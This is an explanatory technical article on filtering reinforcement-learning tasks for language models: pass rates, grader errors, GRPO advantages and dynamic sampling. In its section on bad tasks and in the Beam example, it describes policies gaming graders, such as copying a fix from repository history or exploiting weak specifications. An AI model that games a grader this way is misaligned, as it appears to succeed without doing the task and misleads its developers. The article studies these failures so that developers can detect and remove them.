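# Filtering reinforcement learning tasks for solvability, difficulty and grader agreement

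## Tasks, graders and the ways a training task can be bad

Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks is a method of training language models. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics, programming and, more recently, office work done through software. They get the tasks from public collections, paid vendors and automatic generators, and many are unfit for training. Some are too easy to teach the model anything, some have no solution, and some come with a scoring program that gives wrong verdicts. Filtering means finding such tasks and dropping or repairing them. It can remove most of a pool of tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes cutting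 several million tasks to nearly one million for the final training run of Beam, a large language model.

### A mathematics task and a code task

A task has a problem statement, a grader that turns each attempt into a reward and, where needed, a working environment. A plain mathematics problem needs no environment. Writers differ on whether the environment is part of the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, treat it as a separate product, such as a simulated spreadsheet program, that may serve hundreds of tasks.

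*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a typical mathematics problem: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The equation has one real solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, so that is the reference answer. The model reasons at length and then puts its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a rule-based checker can find it and compare it with the reference. The accuracy reward does not depend on the reasoning.

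Code tasks usually have tests in place of a reference answer. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 such tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task's statement is an issue (a bug report or feature request), and its environment is the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model reads both and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. These are either fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code, or pass-to-pass tests, which already pass on it. The reward is 1 if every test passes on the patched code and 0 otherwise. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue.

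The policy is the model being trained, and an attempt is one sampled try at a task (much of the literature calls this a "rollout" or "sample"). The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts. The true success rate is the share that do what the task asks. The two can differ because graders sometimes accept incorrect attempts and reject correct ones.

A false negative is a correct attempt that the grader rejects. For the equation above, √(a − 3/4) − 1/2 equals the reference answer, but a checker that compares strings would reject it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the simpler example of "1/2" and "0.5". For code, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Gym task from the DVC project whose test relies on a private method and a private flag that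 the issue never names, so a programmer who fixed the bug another way would fail.

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the grader accepts. On a task from the data-analysis library pandas, Zhang and colleagues found a patch that passes every original test but ignores the `into` argument, which the old code handled properly. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Whether an attempt counts as wrong depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

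### How a verdict becomes an update

Many of the systems in this literature train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard method before it needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with an average. For each task the policy makes a group of attempts (64 in the original paper, 16 for DeepSeek-R1, 8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments), and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

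A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i and G is the number of attempts in the group. The algorithm calculates the attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from r_i and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt receives this advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

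Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing attempt gets −0.58. If six of the eight pass, each pass gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

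Rewards are the only input to this formula. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, false positives included, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A group from Zhang and colleagues' training runs shows the same effect with false negatives. A pandas issue asked for a warning that a certain kind of input would cease to be supported, and left the wording open. The hidden test required the original project's sentence word for word. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed on that test alone. By the formula the two have an advantage of +1.73 and the four have −0.58, so the update teaches the policy to recite a sentence. (Zhang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division, which changes the sizes of these numbers and keeps their signs.)

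### Kinds of bad task

The Reflection Team separates the quality of a task from its difficulty. High-quality tasks have "zero noise in their rewards", meaning that each has a sound statement and a grader that rewards only real solutions and always gives the same answer the same reward. Difficulty depends on the model. The distinction is useful because a task can be faulty in itself or poorly matched to the model being trained.

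A task is trivial if the policy passes it every time or nearly every time. Long division is trivial for a model that solves olympiad problems, but may be useful training for a much smaller one. A task can also look trivial because of a flaw, such as a question that gives away the answer or an answer that is easy to guess. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) has a separate filter for guessing, which removes a problem if small models get the right answer in any of eight tries without reasoning first.

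A task is impossible in principle when no honest attempt can earn the reward. Examples include a geometry problem that refers to a missing diagram and a research task that depends on a website the model's sandbox blocks. A task is out of reach when a solution exists but the current policy doesn't find it in the attempts allowed, as with an olympiad problem given to a small model. Both kinds of task show a pass rate of zero, but they call for opposite treatment because a task that is out of reach today may become useful later. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to include some tasks with a 0% pass rate for this reason.

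A mislabelled task has a reference answer or tests that give the wrong verdict on some reasonable attempts. For example, the answer key might list 41 when the correct sum is 42. Such a task can still have a pass rate above zero, because a policy that makes the same mistake will pass, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

An underspecified task leaves out something that the grader checks. If the instruction is to save the results and the grader accepts only one file format, a model that picks another format fails without having done anything wrong. The pandas warning is another example. Underspecified tasks are usually mislabelled too, but the fault may lie in the statement rather than in the tests. As Zhang and colleagues note, a test that requires the exact wording of a message is a fair check for the project that wrote it, and it produces a wrong label only when the model has no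 way of knowing the wording. Such a task can be repaired by adding the missing information to the statement. On one task from the Python library moto, the policy passed none of eight attempts, but after Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the statement, it passed seven.

On an exploitable task, the policy can earn the reward by a shortcut, without doing what the statement asks. A code repository may still contain later commits that include the fix, which the model can look up. A language model acting as judge may approve a response that is just a colon. Shortcuts can exist even when the grader works correctly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) concerns programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a formal specification. If the specification is weak, a program can earn the reward with a correct proof and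 still not do the intended task. For example, if the specification only requires a sorting program to return a sorted list, a program that always returns the empty list meets it. Whether a loophole does damage also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

A task can be bad in several of these ways at once. For example, a code task might have a test that requires a function name that is not in the issue, while the repository's history still contains the original fix. The task is underspecified and mislabelled, and it looks out of reach for a policy that ignores the history. Once the policy learns to read the history, the task is exploitable, and it soon looks trivial. The pass rate has risen from zero to one even though the policy is no better at fixing bugs.

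The worst tasks are both impossible and exploitable. Every pass on such a task is a false positive, and because passes are rare at first, GRPO weights them heavily. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65.

### The usual filter stages

Most pipelines draw on four kinds of check, though few published ones describe all of them in equal detail.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the stage observes |
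|---|---|---|
| Trial run of a known solution | Runs the grader on the untouched starting state and on a reference solution | Whether the reward is attainable, and whether doing nothing earns it |
| Pass-rate filter | Samples several attempts from a model and counts the passes | How often the grader accepts this model's attempts |
| Comparison of graders | Scores the same attempts with different graders, or sets a model judge to probe the tests | Where verdicts differ |
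| Expert review | Asks a person to read the task, or to solve it without seeing the answer | Whether statement, solution and grader fit together, in that person's judgement |

*UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, states the condition for the trial run as R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1, where R is the grader, E₀ is the starting state and E* is the finished state of the reference solution. For Beam's command-line tasks, the Reflection Team ran a reference script and a script that does nothing five times each, and required the reference script to get the full reward every time and the other script to get none. The check catches broken environments and graders that reward doing nothing. It tests only one solution, so a grader that rejects every other correct solution also passes.

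Pass-rate filters differ mainly in their limits. *ProgAgent* (2026), on training agents to use tools, keeps a task if its pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 at every size the task comes in, which removed 35 of 250 candidates. Barber and Denain's interviewees commonly wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) draws a parallel with school and psychological tests, whose designers have long known that a question everybody passes or everybody fails does not distinguish between test takers. The Reflection Team discarded any command-line task that a strong model failed in all of its attempts, but granted that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible.

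Comparing graders helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, while model judges are more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier for a policy to exploit during training. A disagreement shows that a verdict may be wrong, but not which grader is at fault. Some developers also test the grader with new solutions. For Beam's software tasks, one judge looked for a reasonable implementation that the tests would reject, and another looked for an incomplete one that they would accept.

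Expert review is slow, but it can settle questions that pass counts can't. If someone solves a task without seeing the answer, the task is solvable even if its pass rate is zero. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for such a solution before accepting a task with a zero pass rate. The Reflection Team used human experts partly to verify its automated checks.

The order of the stages matters because repairing the statement or the tests changes the pass rate. ProgAgent's pipeline starts with a known solution. An independent agent then writes its own solver to expose mismatches between the instruction and the grader, and the developers measure difficulty only after any repairs.

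### Filtering before training and during it

A developer can filter the task pool once and leave it unchanged. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, started with 36,884 candidates, applied static checks, and kept the tasks that a model solved one, two or three times in four trials, which left 2,699. The developer knows in advance how much compute the filtering will take and can reuse the pool in every later run. But the policy improves during training, so tasks that were moderately difficult at first become trivial.

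The alternative is to keep filtering during training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes remeasuring pass rates with the current policy between major stages of training and removing the tasks that had become easy. In one stage, a scheduler adjusted the difficulty of new tasks during training. Filtering during training can also catch faults that no earlier check could have found. When Beam's policy began exploiting a grader in a new way, the Reflection Team removed the tasks that allowed it.

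Measuring pass rates again accounts for changes in the policy but doesn't correct wrong labels, because the new rates come from the same grader. The ZAYA1-8B developers warn that small grader errors can dominate the remaining training signal once a policy passes nearly every task. A task with zero passes in eight attempts may be impossible, too hard for the current policy, mislabelled or underspecified. Four passes could mean that the task has ideal difficulty or that half the attempts found a shortcut. Such confusions are common enough to matter, since Zhang and colleagues concluded that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged have a test that rejects correct fixes. Most filters observe the reward, and it is an open question how much each can reveal about whether that reward is right.

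## What a pass rate measures

A pass rate estimates the share of attempts at a task that the grader would accept over an unlimited number of attempts. The developer samples n attempts, counts the c attempts that the grader accepts, and calculates c/n. The pass-rate filter that Motif Technologies describes in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) uses five attempts per task, so the estimate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

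Pass@k is a different quantity. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A task with a pass rate of 5% has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@64 of 96%. Papers don't always distinguish pass rate from pass@k. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) use "Pass@K" for the share of K attempts that pass, which is a pass rate. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* calls that share "avg@k" to avoid the confusion.

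A policy with a low pass rate and a high pass@k can already solve the task but rarely does, so reinforcement learning has an existing ability to amplify. The ZAYA1-8B developers say that an earlier checkpoint did well on pass@64, and that reinforcement learning turned much of that ability into a higher average score on single attempts, with longer responses.

### The model and its setup

The same task can have very different pass rates under different conditions. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* therefore assigns each pass rate to a configuration, which includes the model, its tools, limits and prompts, and the harness. The harness is the agent software that passes the model's actions to the environment and returns the results.

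A task's pass rate depends most obviously on the model attempting it. *ProgAgent* selects tasks by the pass rates of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, and then trains Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On MCPMark, a benchmark of tool use, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model passes 3% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a predecessor of V4 Pro, passes 41.5%. A task that V4 Pro passes half the time may therefore be too hard for the models being trained. *ProgAgent* first fine-tunes them on a stronger model's attempts, which should narrow the gap.

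The harness can matter as much. Each ProgAgent task comes in four sizes, which have the same instructions but increasingly large databases. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called its tools one at a time and read every result, its pass@8 fell from 0.95 on the smallest size to 0.42 on the largest. When it wrote programs that called the tools and printed only what it needed, its pass@8 stayed above 0.90 on all four sizes. Some of this gap may come from selection, because the developers chose the tasks by their pass rates under the programming interface.

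*Ignorance or Incompetence?* gives a clearer example, though on only two tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus failed all five attempts at each task when it worked as an agent in a sandbox, finding and writing files. The researchers then removed the tools and put the rules and data directly into a conversation, and the model passed in all ten conversations on each task. One task used a reduced set of data, so the conditions aren't strictly comparable, but the model evidently knew how to do the calculations. Its zero pass rate as an agent probably came from trouble with tools, files or output formats.

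The information supplied with a task also affects the pass rate. The same researchers assembled fifteen professional tasks, some taken or adapted from an existing benchmark. The tasks depend on private conventions, such as the overhead rate in a cost calculation, and the researchers put these conventions in a separate document. With identical instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 0 of 75 attempts without the document and 51 of 75 with it.

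Limits on tokens or time lower a pass rate because an attempt that runs out before it reaches an answer counts as a failure. The ZAYA1-8B developers tested a method that generates sixteen candidate solutions and combines them over several rounds. When they raised the reasoning limit per candidate from 8,000 to 40,000 tokens, the average score on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 80.8% to 89.6%. They also list problems that are "effectively impossible under the current rollout budget" among the usual causes of stalled training.

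Sampling temperature controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next token. At temperature zero, repeated attempts are nearly identical, so almost every task has a pass rate of 0 or 1. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, so a task can have a pass rate between 0 and 1. Pass rates may shift if a developer measures them at one temperature and trains at another.

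Measuring pass rates under training conditions is safest, but it takes a lot of compute. Between training stages, the ZAYA1-8B developers filtered tasks with the model first in instruction mode and then in thinking mode, using settings close to those of training but with a lower length limit. The lower limit makes some tasks look harder than they will be in training. Because these filters removed only easy tasks, they probably kept a few that were too easy.

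### How grader errors change the rate

Even a perfectly measured pass rate is a fact about the grader as well as the model. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and b the chance that a correct attempt fails. Correct attempts that pass make up p(1 − b) of the total, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − p)a. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same two terms to analyse a checker that selects among a model's answers. Their sum is the pass rate:

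q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the policy solves a task half the time, but the tests reject 80% of correct solutions and accept no wrong ones. Then p = 0.5, b = 0.8 and a = 0, which gives q = 0.10, so an easy task looks hard. Eight attempts would all fail the tests 43% of the time, and a filter that requires at least one pass would then drop the task.

Suppose the policy solves a task only 2% of the time, and the grader accepts every correct attempt and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then p = 0.02, a = 0.2 and b = 0, so q is about 0.22, and a nearly unsolvable task looks moderately hard. The task has an 86% chance of at least one pass in eight attempts, and about nine in ten of its passes are false positives.

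In the pandas task that required one exact warning sentence, two of the eight attempts passed and four failed only on the wording. If those four count as correct, the true success rate was 0.75 and b was two thirds, because the grader rejected four of the six correct attempts. This gives the observed pass rate of 0.25.

The identity can also be written as q = a + (1 − a − b)p. The pass rate rises with the true success rate only if a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the pass rate is the same for a policy that always succeeds and one that never does.

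Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the identity for p:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

The correction requires known error rates, and its estimate turns negative when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0, one pass in eight attempts gives an estimated true success rate of −9%.

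*Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the correction to a model judge that finds only about a fifth of the defects in customer-facing agents' work. If the judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on its false alarm rate. If it reports none, the correction can't bound the true rate, and independent human labels are needed. The same problem arises for a task with no passes. When a and q are both zero, the formula gives p = 0 for any b below 1, even if the grader rejected correct attempts among the few sampled.

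Task filtering faces a further obstacle because the rates a and b differ from task to task. A grader with a false-positive rate of 2% over a collection may make no errors on most tasks and accept nearly anything on a few. The rates also depend on the policy, since one model may favour a style of solution that the tests reject while another doesn't. To correct the pass rate of a single task, a developer would have to judge many attempts at that task independently of the grader.

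### Sampling error and selection

With few attempts, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a task with a pass rate of 50%, that is 18 percentage points with eight attempts and 6 points with 64. The error matters most when no attempt passes, because many filters then discard the task. The table gives the chance that a task shows no passes.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
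|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |

A developer who sees no passes in eight attempts has learned little about whether the task is solvable. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* reports Wilson intervals, which give the range of pass rates reasonably compatible with a count. For no passes in five attempts, the interval runs from 0 to 43%, and for five passes in five, it runs from 57% to 100%. A run of 128 failures rules out pass rates above about 2.3% at 95% confidence. This is close to the minimum pass rate of 2 or 3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, which helps explain why some asked for as many as 128 attempts.

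A filter that accepts only a narrow band of pass rates can reject even an ideal task by chance. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps a problem if at least two attempts pass and at least two fail, with four or more attempts at temperature 1.0. With four attempts, exactly two must pass, which happens only 37.5% of the time for a problem with a true pass rate of 50%.

Selection adds a bias known as regression to the mean. If a developer makes five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 5%, and keeps every task with one to four passes, about 226 tasks remain. Their average measured pass rate is 22%, but it falls back to 5% on fresh attempts, because the filter kept tasks that passed more often than their true rate by chance. Likewise, of 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 95%, about 226 have at least one failed attempt and are kept. Their average measured pass rate is 78%,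 and it returns to 95% on fresh attempts. A filtered pool therefore contains more very hard and very easy tasks than the measured pass rates suggest.

A filter becomes stricter than its stated limits when a task must meet them in every one of several measurements. ProgAgent required between one and six passes in eight attempts at each of four sizes. A task with a true pass rate of 75% at every size has a 63% chance of meeting this condition at one size and, if the measurements are independent, a 16% chance of meeting it at all four.

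To learn the real pass rates of a filtered pool, a developer has to sample new attempts. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* covers fifteen tasks, and 40% of the pairings of a task with a model configuration had both passes and failures. Among the seven tasks that its filter kept, the figure was 42.9%. The researchers do not treat the difference as evidence for the filter, because they had used the same attempts to choose the tasks.

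More attempts reduce all these errors, but each one uses compute. Deng and colleagues save some of it by stopping once they know whether a task qualifies. If the only condition is a pass rate above zero, sampling can stop at the first success, so with a limit of sixteen attempts, a task with a pass rate of 25% needs about four on average. If the task must also show a failure, sampling can stop after one of each, which takes three attempts on average at a pass rate of 50%. The saving is smallest on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 5% the average is about eleven attempts, and a task that never passes uses all sixteen. Early stopping also gives up the estimate of the pass rate, because one pass and one failure show that the task belongs in the band but not where in the band it lies.

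### Published difficulty bands

Most published bands use between four and sixteen attempts. The reference model is usually the policy just before reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning has taught it to imitate worked examples. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, uses this approach, as does *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), on a mathematics model, although its developers had first removed the questions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, answered correctly in all eight attempts.

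| Source | Attempts and reference model | Published band | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, mathematics and code | 5, policy before reinforcement learning | above 0, at most 0.8 | 1–4 of 5 |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, instruction following | 5, same policy | above 0, at most 0.4 | 1–2 of 5 |
| *ProgAgent* | 8 at each size, DeepSeek V4 Pro | above 0, below 0.8 | 1–6 of 8 |
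| *VeriGraph* | 8, policy before reinforcement learning | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1–6 of 8 |
| Deng and colleagues, first model | 16, policy before reinforcement learning | 1/16 to 15/16 | 1–15 of 16 |
| Deng and colleagues, second model | 8, policy before reinforcement learning | 1/8 to 6/8 | 1–6 of 8 |
| *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* | 8, policy before reinforcement learning | neither all right nor all wrong | 1–7 of 8 |
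| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | n ≥ 4, current fine-tuned checkpoint | 2/n to (n − 2)/n | 2 to n − 2 of n |

Three of the bands have different limits but amount to the same rule of one to six passes in eight attempts. The decimals suggest more precision than eight attempts can provide. VeriGraph's lower limit of 0.1, for example, excludes only the tasks with no passes.

Developers also adjust the band to suit the policy. Deng and colleagues tightened theirs for the second model because its starting checkpoint was stronger. After training it for 160 steps, they used the resulting checkpoint to filter additional tasks for the last 40 steps. ZAYA1-8B's first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 problems with earlier pass rates of at most 0.75, most of them well below that, and filtering between later stages raised the minimum difficulty further. Other developers filter during training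 by discarding groups without mixed rewards.

Some filters use a pass rate to measure something other than the difficulty of the whole task. Web research is expensive to sample, so Deng and colleagues had a larger model answer each web question 32 times from memory and kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. This removes questions that need no search. But a question with a wrong reference answer would probably score zero, and the rule would keep it because it has no lower limit.

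There is little direct evidence about where the limits should be. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains on open-ended requests graded against written criteria, compared several bands of the initial policy's pass rate. It settled on 20–50%, partly because that range supplied the roughly 8,000 examples that its training budget allowed. Removing the filter lowered the score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of user requests, by 6.8 percentage points. A band of 10–30% did worst of those tried, but it contained only 3,500 examples, so the result may reflect the smaller amount of data rather than the difficulty. The paper concludes that having a filter matters considerably more than its exact limits.

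### Comparison with item response theory

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and psychological tests, models an examinee's chance of passing a test item based on the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest models, an item is most informative about an examinee who has an even chance of passing it, and it carries no information if everybody passes or everybody fails.

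The ZAYA1-8B developers use this theory directly. One stage of their training draws on 400 puzzle generators, each with an adjustable difficulty d, and they model the pass rate as

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − μ)/s))

Here μ is the difficulty at which the model passes half the time, and s determines how gradually the pass rate falls as difficulty rises. The developers don't know μ and s in advance, so they keep a set of weighted candidate pairs for each generator. They draw a pair according to the weights, calculate the difficulty at which it predicts a 50% pass rate, and sample a group of attempts at that difficulty. They then raise the weights of the pairs that predicted the result well, and repeat. A single starting difficulty would not have worked for all generators, because some remain solvable at difficulties above 100, while the model rarely solves others even at zero.

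Some versions of this theory have a counterpart to the identity for grader errors. They add a floor to the curve for examinees who guess correctly, and a ceiling below 1 for able examinees who slip. The floor corresponds to a and the ceiling to 1 − b. The ZAYA1-8B curve has neither. If a puzzle checker accepted a fifth of wrong answers, the procedure would still target a pass rate of 50%, but at that difficulty the model would truly solve only 37.5% of the puzzles.

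Because many people take the same test, test designers can separate an item's difficulty from an examinee's ability. They can also notice when strong examinees fail an item that weak ones pass, which is a common sign of a wrong answer key. Most developers of training tasks lack this advantage, and they can't do either of these things with a pass rate from one model.

Test items and training tasks also differ in purpose, since a test item should distinguish between examinees and a training task should improve the learner. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* therefore treats mixed results as a description of a task's outcomes, and notes that the training signal also depends on the learner, the variety of its attempts and the training algorithm.

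## Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If all eight attempts pass, every reward is 1 and so is the group's mean, so the numerator of the advantage formula, r_i − mean, is zero for each attempt. The numerator is also zero if all eight fail, because every reward and the mean are 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is zero in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage is then zero.

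A group in which every attempt gets the same reward is called a zero-variance group. A group with at least one pass and one failure is a mixed group. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started from. This penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so a zero-variance group still pulls the policy slightly back toward that model.

Let p be the policy's pass rate on a task. (The previous section used p for the true success rate, but only the grader's verdicts matter here.) If the attempts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

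1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a pass rate of 50%, a group of eight is mixed 99% of the time. At 5%, it is mixed 34% of the time, and a group of sixteen is mixed 56% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so a task with a 95% pass rate wastes as many groups as one with a 5% pass rate. Larger groups don't save compute, because sixteen attempts at one task with a 5% pass rate yield 0.56 mixed groups on average, whereas eight attempts at each of two such tasks yield 0.67.

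The waste can be large. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the harder problems of the MATH collection, with eight attempts per group. Without a filter, all attempts failed in 36% of the groups and all passed in 14%, so the model could learn from only half of the groups.

### How much a rare success counts

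Suppose one attempt in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the pass gets the advantage of +2.65 mentioned earlier and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. If a share s of the group passes, each pass gets √((1 − s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). When half the attempts pass, these are +1 and −1. In a group of sixteen with one pass, the pass gets +3.87.

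Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a model judge scores seven attempts at 0.90 and the eighth at 0.92, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, as if seven attempts had failed and one had passed. With such a judge, zero-variance groups are rare, but the update may amplify differences that are only noise.

Liu and colleagues objected in 2025 that the division makes a task's weight in training depend on its difficulty, and they proposed a variant without it, called Dr. GRPO. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes the variant as correcting biases from reward normalization and response length.

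The size of this effect depends on the group size. Averaged over many groups, the update for a task points in the direction that raises the task's pass rate. That direction has the same weight for every task without the division, but Singh and colleagues note that the weight varies with the pass rate when the division is included. For groups of eight, the weight is about 1.9 for a task with a pass rate of 50% and 2.5 for a task with a pass rate of 5%, a third more. For groups of 64, the weights are about 2.0 and 4.3. GRPO with the division therefore doesn't maximise the average pass rate, because it gives more weight to a percentage point gained on a very hard or very easy task than to a point gained on a middling one.

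Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Extra weight on hard tasks may be welcome, since a policy that has just solved a problem for the first time has more to learn from that attempt than from its tenth success on an easy one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantage of correct attempts on hard tasks beyond what the division already does. The same extra weight is harder to defend on tasks that the policy passes 95% of the time. If one of eight attempts at such a task fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65, even though the failure may come from a formatting slip or a grader error.

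Removing the division doesn't help with zero-variance groups, because their numerator is zero in either version.

### Dynamic sampling

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, one of four changes to GRPO in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In its main experiment, each update works as follows:

1. The system draws 512 tasks and samples 16 attempts at each.
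2. It grades the attempts and discards every group in which none or all 16 are correct.
3. It puts the remaining groups in a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, it draws more tasks and repeats the first two steps.
4. Once the buffer is full, it calculates the advantages and updates the policy.

The rule for discarding groups depends only on whether the answers are correct. The reward also includes a penalty for overlong responses, so a group of 16 correct answers can still have unequal rewards. With plain GRPO, the model would learn from this group to write shorter answers, but dynamic sampling discards it.

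If a share m of the groups is mixed, filling the buffer takes about 1/m times as many attempts as plain GRPO uses. That is twice as many when half the groups are mixed and five times as many when a fifth are. The number of attempts needed tends to rise during training because the policy masters more tasks. *DAPO* reports that the share of tasks with only correct attempts kept growing. In plain GRPO, this growth leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the updates noisier.

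Dynamic sampling replaces groups that would have contributed nothing to the update with others from the same pool, so the average direction of the update stays the same. Each update draws on more groups that contribute, which makes it less noisy and, before the optimizer rescales it, larger. In this respect dynamic sampling resembles training with a bigger batch, and the policy would learn the same things from plain GRPO with more attempts.

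The developers tested the four changes, along with a filter for overlong responses, on Qwen2.5-32B. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, and averaged over 32 rounds of evaluation. Plain GRPO scored 30%. The other changes, added one after another, raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Because this gain was measured with all the other changes already in place, dynamic sampling may have a different effect on plain GRPO.

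The report includes no count of the extra attempts, but the developers say the overall training time hardly changed. They give two reasons. First, in a system that waits for all responses before it updates, the longest responses determine how long sampling takes, so extra attempts can run on hardware that would otherwise be idle. Second, the policy needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. The first reason doesn't apply if the hardware is already fully occupied or if the developer pays by the token.

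*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more compute and raised the quantity that the algorithm optimises, but did not raise accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the method removes individual correct responses from a group. The method in *DAPO* removes only whole groups, so this result is weak evidence about that method.

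A different objection, raised in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that with a fixed group size, hard tasks are likely to produce no passes, so dynamic sampling keeps discarding them and the model trains mostly on tasks of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, a task with a 5% pass rate is kept about a third as often as one with a 50% pass rate. Plain GRPO has the same bias, since it learns nothing from the groups that dynamic sampling would discard. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes giving hard tasks more attempts.

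The main benefit of sampling a task until it has at least one pass and one failure is that hard tasks stay in the batch the policy trains on. The saving in attempts is smaller. At a pass rate of 5%, this method needs about 20 attempts per task on average, compared with about 24 for each mixed group when the system uses fixed groups of eight.

### Narrower bands during training

A zero-variance filter keeps a group of sixteen attempts whether one passes or eight do. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether it is better to keep only groups with pass rates near the middle. Their system samples attempts from the current policy, calculates each group's pass rate, discards groups outside a chosen band, and refills the batch.

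Their argument for the middle starts from a common training objective, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the initial model. The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly the objective discourages change. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies the probability of every response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the initial model passes a task at rate p, the divergence between the initial model and the ideal policy is

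D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

D is zero when p is 0 or 1, because no response is then better than any other and the initial model is already ideal. For values in between, Bae and colleagues state the bound

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side contains p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. Some developers also rank tasks by this variance. It is highest at a pass rate of 50%, and Bae and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the most from tasks with that pass rate.

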